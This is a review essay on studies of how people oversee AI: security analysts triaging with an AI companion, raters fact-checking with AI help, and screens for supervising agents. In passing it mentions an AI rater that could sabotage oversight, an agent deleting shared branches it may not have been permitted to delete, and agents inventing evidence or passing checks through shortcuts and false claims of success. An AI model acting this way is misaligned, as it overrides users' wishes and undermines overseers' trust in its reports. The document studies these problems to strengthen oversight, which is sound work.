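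*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups of people judging simulated security alarms. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The group with more false alarms worked 40% more slowly, and its precision, the share of the alarms it judged real that were real, was 47% lower. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity. The lower precision doesn't imply worse judgment, because precision also falls when more of the alarms are false. Someone who confirms 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half the alarms are false and 39% when 86% are.

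### When a flag is worth investigating

Expecting a flag to be false is not always a good reason to ignore it. If *p* is the chance that it is real, closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is therefore cheaper when *p* is above

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

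If a missed attack costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for escalation is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The flags in the example, at 1.6%, would not be worth escalating without further evidence unless a missed attack cost more than about 62 times as much as a false alarm.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used this formula to design an alert screen that combines a calibrated confidence score with a recommendation based on the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms. They tested the design only in a simulation, with fixed rules in place of human analysts. Two statistical models scored alerts from a public dataset of network traffic. The baseline rule escalated alerts that scored at least 50%. A second rule, meant to represent an analyst misled by raw confidence scores, used a threshold of 70%, and the rule for the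 proposed screen used 9.1%. The table gives the results for one of the models, with a missed attack weighted 10 and a false alarm weighted 1.

| Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (50%) | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Raw confidence (70%) | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Proposed screen (9.1%) | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

With the other model, the proposed rule cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77. But the raw confidence rule also had a slightly lower cost than the baseline, so the simulation doesn't consistently show that using raw scores does harm.

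The large savings come mostly from the lower threshold, which Chowdhury and Tanvir chose to suit the costs. They assumed that analysts would follow the screen's recommendation, which an experiment would need to test. A safety rule also escalates any alert scoring between 45% and 55%, but it never changes a decision because the screen already recommends escalating everything above 9.1%. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned an experiment with 40 students and practitioners but have not run it.

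The formula suggests that showing whether an alert is above the threshold for escalation would be more useful than labeling it "low confidence". An analyst might close an alert marked "15% likely to be an attack", even though 15% is well above the threshold at these costs.

### An AI companion at a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the security operations center (SOC) of a large university. Two PhD students worked there as analysts and built an AI agent, the Companion, to help with triage. Six other analysts then used it on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, with three of them handling 100 of the tickets. Most of the SOC's analysts were students working part-time, but its managers gave the Companion only to experienced analysts, who had all worked there for at least six months.

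Before the analysts started, the researchers explained the Companion's limitations to them and told them to treat its output as "decision support rather than authoritative judgment". Every analyst received this instruction, so the study shows how analysts worked under an advisory label but can't show whether the label affected them.

The Companion made the same lookups an analyst would. It checked the outside address against threat databases, searched the SOC's logs for the computer that had contacted it, and used internal records to identify the device and its owner. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. It then drafted a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action. Analysts could see each step, ask questions and rewrite the Companion's standing instructions.

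In the first four weeks, analysts used the software for only three tickets. Its drafts described lookup results in text, which a language model can invent, so analysts could not be sure a result was real without repeating the lookup. One insisted on doing so every time. On May 28, the researchers made the software attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, as analysts did in their own reports. The model could not create these images itself. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in the final reports for 95 of the 105 tickets after the change.

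In the last four weeks of tracking, analysts used the Companion on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots probably explain part of the increase in use, but analysts had also gained experience with the tool and adapted it to their habits, and the researchers had improved its report layout.

A screenshot proves that a result is genuine, but not that it is relevant. One alert linked to a page about known malware, only as background. The Companion looked up the malware and then wrote as though it were on the university's computer. The analyst rejected that verdict, but a screenshot of the malware page would have been genuine.

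Screenshots also can't show what the AI failed to look up. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested several AI triage methods on a benchmark, without human analysts, and found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete evidence gathering. A new design cut the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. An analyst who checks only the evidence in a draft may overlook evidence the AI failed to gather.

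### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts used the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 final reports (91%), including 35 that reproduced it essentially word for word. They agreed with its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). They were thus more willing to accept its research than its judgment, roughly as instructed, though they might have done the same without the instruction.

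The next table compares the verdicts. Some of its entries follow from other totals in the paper.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts chose a less serious verdict than the Companion on 34 tickets and a more serious one on two. They accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Banstola and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that analysts did not overtrust the AI, but nearly all of them made the verdict less serious. An analyst who questioned the AI only when it flagged a threat would produce a similar record, and would miss any attack that it called benign. The 38 benign verdicts may all have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to check.

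Analysts often had a good reason to lower a verdict. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts they changed to benign, 15 involved traffic to a Cloudflare service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use this service, but so do students with their own projects, and the analysts knew how common that was at a university, while the Companion did not. The analysts were probably right about most of these tickets, but a real attack through the service could look much like harmless traffic, and they might close it for the same reason.

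On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. They may have settled the question themselves, but anyone who later read only the final report would not know the AI had been unsure. The warning on Robert Williams's facial recognition match similarly disappeared after a witness picked him out.

The researchers found one case in which the Companion invented evidence. It named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. One case is not enough to estimate how often analysts would catch such errors.

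### How checking changed over the months

Analysts went from repeating lookups to inspecting screenshots, and came to rely on the Companion more. Toward the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts rarely questioned it directly, sending follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets. They still gathered some evidence themselves, since 51 of the final reports contained images the Companion had not captured.

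The median similarity between the drafts and the final reports was 96.7%, although even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50% because they described the same incident. Median similarity was 98.2% when analysts had written their own instructions for the Companion and 69.8% under the original ones. Banstola and colleagues link this kind of customization to greater trust, but the higher similarity could also just mean that a draft in the analyst's preferred layout needs less editing.

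None of these measures shows how carefully analysts read the evidence. Screenshots may have let them check just as well in less time, or may have made them confident enough to check less. The researchers could have distinguished between these by planting errors in the drafts at different points in the study, though this would have been risky with live security alerts.

Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared that people would check AI output less. They rated over-reliance as the most serious of five AI risks, and a few admitted that they did not always verify AI output. One manager predicted that once a tool usually works, people will "skip the review, because it's easier", and then keep skipping it. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they describe a change that might not show up in the Companion's records.

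The Companion appears to have saved time. Its two most frequent users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They had earlier estimated that tickets took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The third user took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. All three said it saved them time. But they chose which tickets to use it on, nobody had timed their manual work, and they may have saved some of the time by checking less.

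### When the AI clears an attack

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) shows how a wrong "not malicious" verdict can affect analysts. The randomized trial tested an AI agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer. 167 professional security analysts from outside the company each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and correctly identifying an attack counted four times as much as correctly clearing an email.

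One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, along with a notice that its "malicious" verdicts were correct about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some by reversing verdicts and substituting plausible explanations. The table shows how often analysts in each group judged an email malicious.

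| Agent's verdict | Without AI | With the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious, and right | 35% | 14% |
| Not malicious, but wrong | 83% | 54% |

The agent's "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, but its "not malicious" verdicts had a large effect. When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% without AI. This happened even though they had seen the notice that about one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong. Everyone who saw the verdicts also saw the notice, so the trial can't show whether analysts would have missed more attacks without it.

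The verdicts still helped analysts overall. Each queue contained five attacks, one of which the agent had cleared, and 20 harmless emails, one of which it had flagged. At the rates in the table, an analyst in either group would find about 4.1 of the five attacks, but one with the agent's verdicts would raise about three false alarms instead of seven. Someone who copied the agent would find four attacks and raise one false alarm.

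The agent changed which attacks analysts missed. Without it, they were about as likely to catch the attacks it would have cleared as any others, but with it they tended to miss the same attacks it did, which made them a weaker check on its mistakes. This could matter more if attackers learned what kinds of email the agent clears.

Bono draws a different conclusion from the same result. Since analysts usually agree when the agent clears an email, he recommends letting it close those emails without human review, as Microsoft's product already does. That would save a lot of time, but analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, and they caught 83% when they could not see its verdict. A SOC could keep some of this protection by having analysts review a sample of cleared emails with the verdict hidden. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation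 in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work.

### Confident wording and styles of explanation

How an AI words its advice may also affect whether people follow it. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, had 34 people classify emails and 24 classify records of network traffic. None were professional security analysts. They could question an AI assistant on half of their cases. In the email task, the odds that people followed the AI's advice were nearly five times as high when the AI gave a definite answer. However, the researchers did not vary the wording at random, and the AI may have been more definite about emails that were easier to judge.

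Across both tasks, participants who were initially wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 28 cases and rejected it in 14. In another eight cases, participants who were initially right switched to the AI's wrong answer. Tariq and colleagues do not report how often participants kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, so it is unclear how well participants told good advice from bad. The study used Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models.

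In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four ways for a security assistant to explain its recommendations. The first was a confidence bar, and the second was a written reason of two or three sentences. The third was a "what if" explanation of what would have changed the AI's recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying different values. The fourth was a hybrid that showed a confidence bar and let people open a written reason. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

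| Explanation | Alerts judged correctly | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The hybrid and "what if" explanations did significantly better than the confidence bar or written reason alone, but did not differ significantly from each other. The "what if" version took the most time and effort, perhaps because it made people test the AI's reasoning. With confidence bars alone, 42% of participants said they glanced at the bars but rarely looked at the details.

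Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong or give separate results for right and wrong advice. The better explanations might have helped people catch the AI's errors, or only led them to accept more of its correct advice. The study also reports higher "trust calibration" for the hybrid style, but measured this with a questionnaire about trust in automation. A high score there can mean that people trusted the AI more, whether or not its advice was reliable.

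Rajhans reports that less experienced participants tended to trust the written reasons too much, but still recommends them as the main explanation for junior analysts, with the "what if" version as a backup. Making the "what if" version the main explanation would fit that finding better, if junior analysts have time for the extra work. Analysts in a busy SOC may not use explanations at all. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of an AI tool that explained its output, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

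## AI fact-checking help for people who rate AI outputs

The university's analysts kept the Companion's research more often than its verdicts. A team at Google DeepMind separated the two by giving some reviewers an AI's research without its verdict. These reviewers were raters, people AI developers pay to judge what their models write.

### Why raters get help from AI

Developers use raters' judgments to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people indicate which of a model's answers are better, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those. If raters believe fluent falsehoods, the training rewards the model for writing them. These falsehoods become harder to spot as models write longer answers on harder subjects.

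Developers can also use another AI as the rater. AI raters are easier to scale than human ones and often more accurate, but they may share blind spots with the model they rate, and a very capable one might sabotage the process. Many researchers therefore want people to keep making some of the judgments with an AI's help, an approach called amplified or scalable oversight. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), written critiques from an AI have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the AI sometimes invents flaws.

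A rater who simply adopts the AI's opinion adds nothing to it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) therefore focuses on cases where the AI was unsure and people had the best chance of improving on its opinion.

### Ten groups of raters

The task was to decide whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct.

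The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict, so a confidence of 62% means nearly four in ten usable runs reached the opposite conclusion.

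The assistant was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and unaided raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. A developer could therefore accept the assistant's confident verdicts and send the other sentences to people. When the researchers did this, using majority votes from unaided raters, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

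They then tested whether the assistant could help people with those 280 hard sentences, even though it did worse on them than the people did. They divided raters recruited online into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without the assistant. The others saw different parts of its output, such as its search results, the quotes it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One of these groups saw two reports supporting opposite verdicts.

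Every rater who had the assistant received several warnings about it. A tutorial explained that it was still learning and could make mistakes, and that raters should give it only as much weight as they thought valid. Its output appeared on the screen under the title "Experimental AI-generated Factcheck", with a note that it could be misleading. Any verdict had the words "could be incorrect" beside it.

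### Evidence without a verdict

The table shows how often raters judged the 280 sentences correctly. The figure of 45% is calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
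| Someone who copies every verdict | 100% | 0% | 60.5% |

(One caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but 67.3% appears several times elsewhere and fits the other figures.)

Search results and quotes raised accuracy by six points. Nearly all the gain came on sentences the assistant had judged correctly, although these raters never saw its verdicts. They did about as well as unaided raters on sentences it had misjudged. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may still have been sound in those cases and that the assistant may have gone wrong later, in its reasoning.

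Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence helped more when the assistant was right but did serious harm when it was wrong. By a rough calculation, the full report prevented about half of the mistakes raters would otherwise have made on sentences the assistant got right, but led them to answer wrongly on about a quarter of the sentences they would otherwise have got right when the assistant was wrong. Raters could therefore partly tell good verdicts from bad ones, but they did no better overall than those who saw only the evidence.

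The harm from the full report is better supported (p < 0.001) than the overall benefit of evidence (p = 0.023). That benefit was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons with the unaided group, so it is more likely to be due to chance. Accuracy with evidence was also not significantly higher than with the full report or with search results alone (68.7%).

Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance (p = 0.042). Showing a verdict alone did not, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because the largest estimated drop in accuracy among the displays without a significant effect was almost as big as the drop for a verdict with confidence.

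These raters over-relied on the assistant despite repeated warnings. Unlike the disclaimer experiments, the study had no group that saw the assistant without warnings, so it cannot show whether the warnings reduced over-reliance.

In a further test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong rose from about 61% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to fully explain their lower accuracy.

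### When the full report would be better

The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. Compared with showing the evidence alone, showing the full report raised rating accuracy by about 7 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by about 19 when the verdict was wrong. At those rates, the full report would produce more correct ratings only if the assistant were right on more than about 74% of the sentences.

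The assistant easily passed that mark on sentences where it was confident. But it was also more accurate on those sentences than people were, with or without its help, so a developer had little reason to ask them. If raters see only the doubtful sentences, a display that includes the assistant's verdict is less suitable, because the verdict is most likely to be wrong on those sentences.

### Getting people to read the evidence

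All the displays made raters slower than they were when working alone, and those with search results or quotes added the most time. This raises costs for a developer who pays by the hour, but it also suggests that raters were using the evidence, which can help them only if they read it.

Written explanations may reduce how much evidence people read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two documents that the AI had used. Of those who got no real explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one.

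Reading less evidence did not clearly make people rely on the AI more. Participants relied on about 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, and neither rate differed significantly by type of explanation. The people who read less may have judged correctly that an explanation or a single document was enough.

The study also suggests that evidence should be easy to reach. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to evidence on other websites. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, and in a pilot, people given unlimited time read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI.

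### Two opposed cases

Showing raters the best case for each side is another way to avoid pushing them toward one verdict. In the Google DeepMind experiment, this prevented over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. Raters who saw the two opposing reports were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than unaided raters. They did no better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong, so they may have ignored it. The two reports together were twice as long as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

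A shorter debate worked better in a recent experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

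Guessing would have produced 50%, so about half of the gain could have come from people giving up mistaken beliefs and then choosing at random. The debate still did better than the single advocate, which was closer to a report with a verdict. The two experiments differed in length, subject matter and models, so it is unclear why debate helped in only one of them.

### Help that stops helping

The benefit of evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. Jain and colleagues later ran more experiments with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the 280 hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Search results and quotes no longer significantly changed accuracy, and the full report with a confidence score lowered it to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

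The earlier figures help explain why. Out of 100 hard sentences, an unaided newcomer would be right and the assistant wrong on about 24, while the assistant would be right and the newcomer wrong on about 17. The assistant was therefore right in only about 42% of their disagreements, so anyone who moved toward its verdicts indiscriminately would lose accuracy. As raters improve, they make fewer mistakes for the assistant to correct and have more right answers that it could lead them to change.

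Between the two waves, the researchers repeated the evidence display with 264 people, many of whom could have done the task before. Combining these raters' majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave the study's best accuracy, 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination with unaided raters. But individual raters in this group were right on 75.1% of the hard sentences, barely more than the practiced raters without help. Much of the apparent gain from evidence may therefore have come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge.

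Some of the improvement in unaided raters may have come from less able raters dropping out rather than from practice. Either way, a display that helped raters one month may harm raters in a later month, and the developer will notice only by continuing to test some raters without it.

### From facts to safety judgments

Overseers do more than check sentences against the web. They may also have to judge whether a model is being deceptive or whether an agent's plan is dangerous, and there is often no quote they can look up to decide. Jain led two further studies that covered such tasks, so the three studies are not fully independent. Jain has left Google DeepMind to help start Sampura Research, a nonprofit working on ways to combine human and AI judgment.

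*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which more than 420 raters answered questions in areas ranging from science to deception. On questions where the model was least confident, some raters saw its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. This raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

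The paper calls this over-reliance, but the model's wrong answers did not lower raters' accuracy. A more cautious reading is that the help worked mainly when the model was right. Raters also tended to stick with the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was correct.

The larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer loss. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on eight safety-relevant datasets. Three people judged each item without help, three others with one form of AI help, and three more with a second form. The first form was a list of up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, with short reasons. The researchers put the list in random order and hid the model's confidence to avoid favoring the first answer. In the second form, Gemini 3 Flash broke each item into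 smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The table shows how often the most common answer among the three raters was correct. "Right" and "wrong" describe the answer the same model gave on its own. The figures for when the model was right are calculated from other published results.

| Raters | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
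| Unaided, compared with Claude | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Claude's possible answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters became much less useful as a check on the model. Without help, they were right and Claude was wrong on about 13% of items, compared with about 7% when they had Claude's list of answers. A developer who already has the model's answer gains most from a rater on those items.

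### How help led raters astray

Offering alternatives did not make raters consider them seriously. When Claude's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about deception and 16% of the time on one about which of two replies a user preferred. Raters could not see which answer Claude preferred, so they may have found the reasons given for that answer more persuasive, or the items may have misled people and the model in the same way.

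The smaller questions were meant to leave raters some of the work, but often did not. On the largest dataset, which covered cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of them. In most sessions, raters had no questions left to answer, so they were mainly reviewing a verdict one part at a time.

One example from Shi and colleagues involves a trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips. The agent's report to its manager mentioned the tips, so the dataset classed it as not deceptive. All three unaided raters agreed, with confidence of 50% to 75%. Claude's list included both answers but gave a stronger case for "deceptive", and all three raters who saw it chose that answer, with confidence of only 25% to 50%. They followed the advice even though they were less sure than the unaided raters, so a warning that only increased their doubt might not have helped.

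The researchers chose this example for its large effect, so it is not typical. The help could also mislead raters who were not copying the model. In another example, Gemini correctly answered a question about a Danish film director, but the three raters each followed a different chain of its smaller questions and reached a different wrong name.

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because their records do not show that raters were randomly assigned to conditions. The model's standalone answer could also differ from the advice raters saw. In two datasets, which contained 39% of the items, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. On one of these, a test of factual questions, the list of possible answers lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of that loss may therefore reflect poorer advice rather than greater deference. When the researchers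 scored individual raters and weighted each dataset equally, the drop in accuracy on items the model got wrong was smaller but still clear, at about 13 points with the list and 11 with the smaller questions.

Neither form of help showed raters only the evidence, without the model's answers. Shi and colleagues consider evidence-only help a promising next step, but the support for it so far comes from one fact-checking task and from raters with little practice.

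### Unsafe plans for a household robot

One of the eight datasets asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. People working alone were good at spotting unsafe tasks. Among tasks that specified the objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Claude accepted, and accepted only two that Claude correctly refused.

Raters lost some of this advantage when they had help. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Claude's list of possible answers and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions, which means they approved about 19% and 15% of these plans instead of 10%. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so the help may simply have made them more willing to approve plans. Overall accuracy on the held-out test items, which included both kinds of plan, changed much less (84.7% without help, 82.6% with the list and 84.1%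 with the smaller questions). A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the increase in unsafe plans approved.

Only 11 people rated this dataset unaided, compared with 21 and 43 in the other two groups, so a few unusually careful raters could account for much of the difference. Some of the official answers are also debatable, such as the one in which the robot is supposed to refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

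## Screens for overseeing AI agents

The raters who judged the household robot's plans could read each plan in full before deciding. Someone supervising an AI agent as it works often sees only its next step, and the facts that make that step safe or dangerous may have appeared much earlier.

### What an overseer sees

Most agent systems keep a trace, a record of the agent's steps that can include its plan, the commands it ran, the pages it visited and its own comments. Many also pause for a person's approval before certain actions. Some add an automated monitor, a separate program that examines the agent's actions and displays a flag or a risk score when one looks dangerous. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists other controls, such as a preview of the agent's plan and a button to pause the agent or take over.

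Traces of agents' work are often too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers, who tended to spot-check such records.

Approval requests can give users too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example and counts 31 incident reports, out of 290, that involved this problem. In another 80 or so, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they faced hundreds of requests per session.

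### Being right and being allowed

Judging whether an agent's recommendation is correct is a different task from deciding whether to let the agent act on it. Suppose an agent is "95% sure" that deleting some old files will fix a fault. If that confidence is well calibrated, it helps the overseer judge whether the deletion will work, but not whether to allow it. Permission depends on what the user asked for, who else needs the files and whether anyone can restore them.

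Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent told to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. It could have been certain that the branches were old and still have had no permission to delete them. Software practitioners seem to make the same distinction between certainty and permission. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they cared about whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it.

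To decide whether to permit an agent's action, an overseer needs the user's original instruction, the exact action, its effects and a way to reverse it, preferably from a source other than the agent. Anthropic's automated check on its coding agent receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

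### A clearer trace and more confident mistakes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent's work and tried to design a better screen for checking it. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser, and its standard screen lists every step with screenshots and summaries.

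In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Person and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

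The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct on wrong answers | Correct on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
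| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. The flowchart may also have done badly because it shows the agent's process but hides mistakes within each step. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace in a new screen. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red X, and clicking on it took the participant to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers on the standard screen and four on the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The second row of this table was calculated from the published averages.

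| | Standard screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new screen, though in such a small study this could be chance. They didn't catch more errors. Accuracy rose by two judgments out of 48, both because participants rejected fewer right answers.

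The change in confidence is more worrying. On the standard screen, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, and in real work that doubt might have led some of them to look again. On the new screen, the two groups were about equally sure. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is thin, since the confidence interval for the increase only just excludes zero.

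The green check marks may be partly to blame, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers filled in the requirements by hand from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the screen showed a green check mark. Participants could easily mistake the mark for an independent check, though it only repeated the agent's claim. The researchers didn't test the screen without check marks. They also let participants use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the screens.

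### Checking the wrong thing

A passed test can reassure people in much the same way, even when they know it proves little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small Python programs with a coding agent. The programs had to pass automatic checks that, according to the instructions, covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was right. This warning was a kind of advisory label on a pass.

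In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but had a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at four or five out of five.

Participants did their own checking in addition to the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but it produced evidence of the defect in only 35. One program, for example, ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Since everyone read the same instructions, the experiment can't show whether the caution made people check more. It does show that people who are willing to check can still miss a defect because they don't know what to test, and wording the caution more strongly wouldn't fix that.

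### The fly that stood in for the group

An AI agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin, and the agent would have passed if the team had checked only its output. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

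In a different task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher on the testing project checked this quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong.

Passi and Singh argue that agent screens should show cues like this, which help someone notice a failure while there is still time to act, instead of showing everything. They call this actionable, as opposed to exhaustive, transparency. However, the leg plot can't catch every failure. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks normal. A screen built around a few cues therefore needs someone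 who knows which failures the cues would miss.

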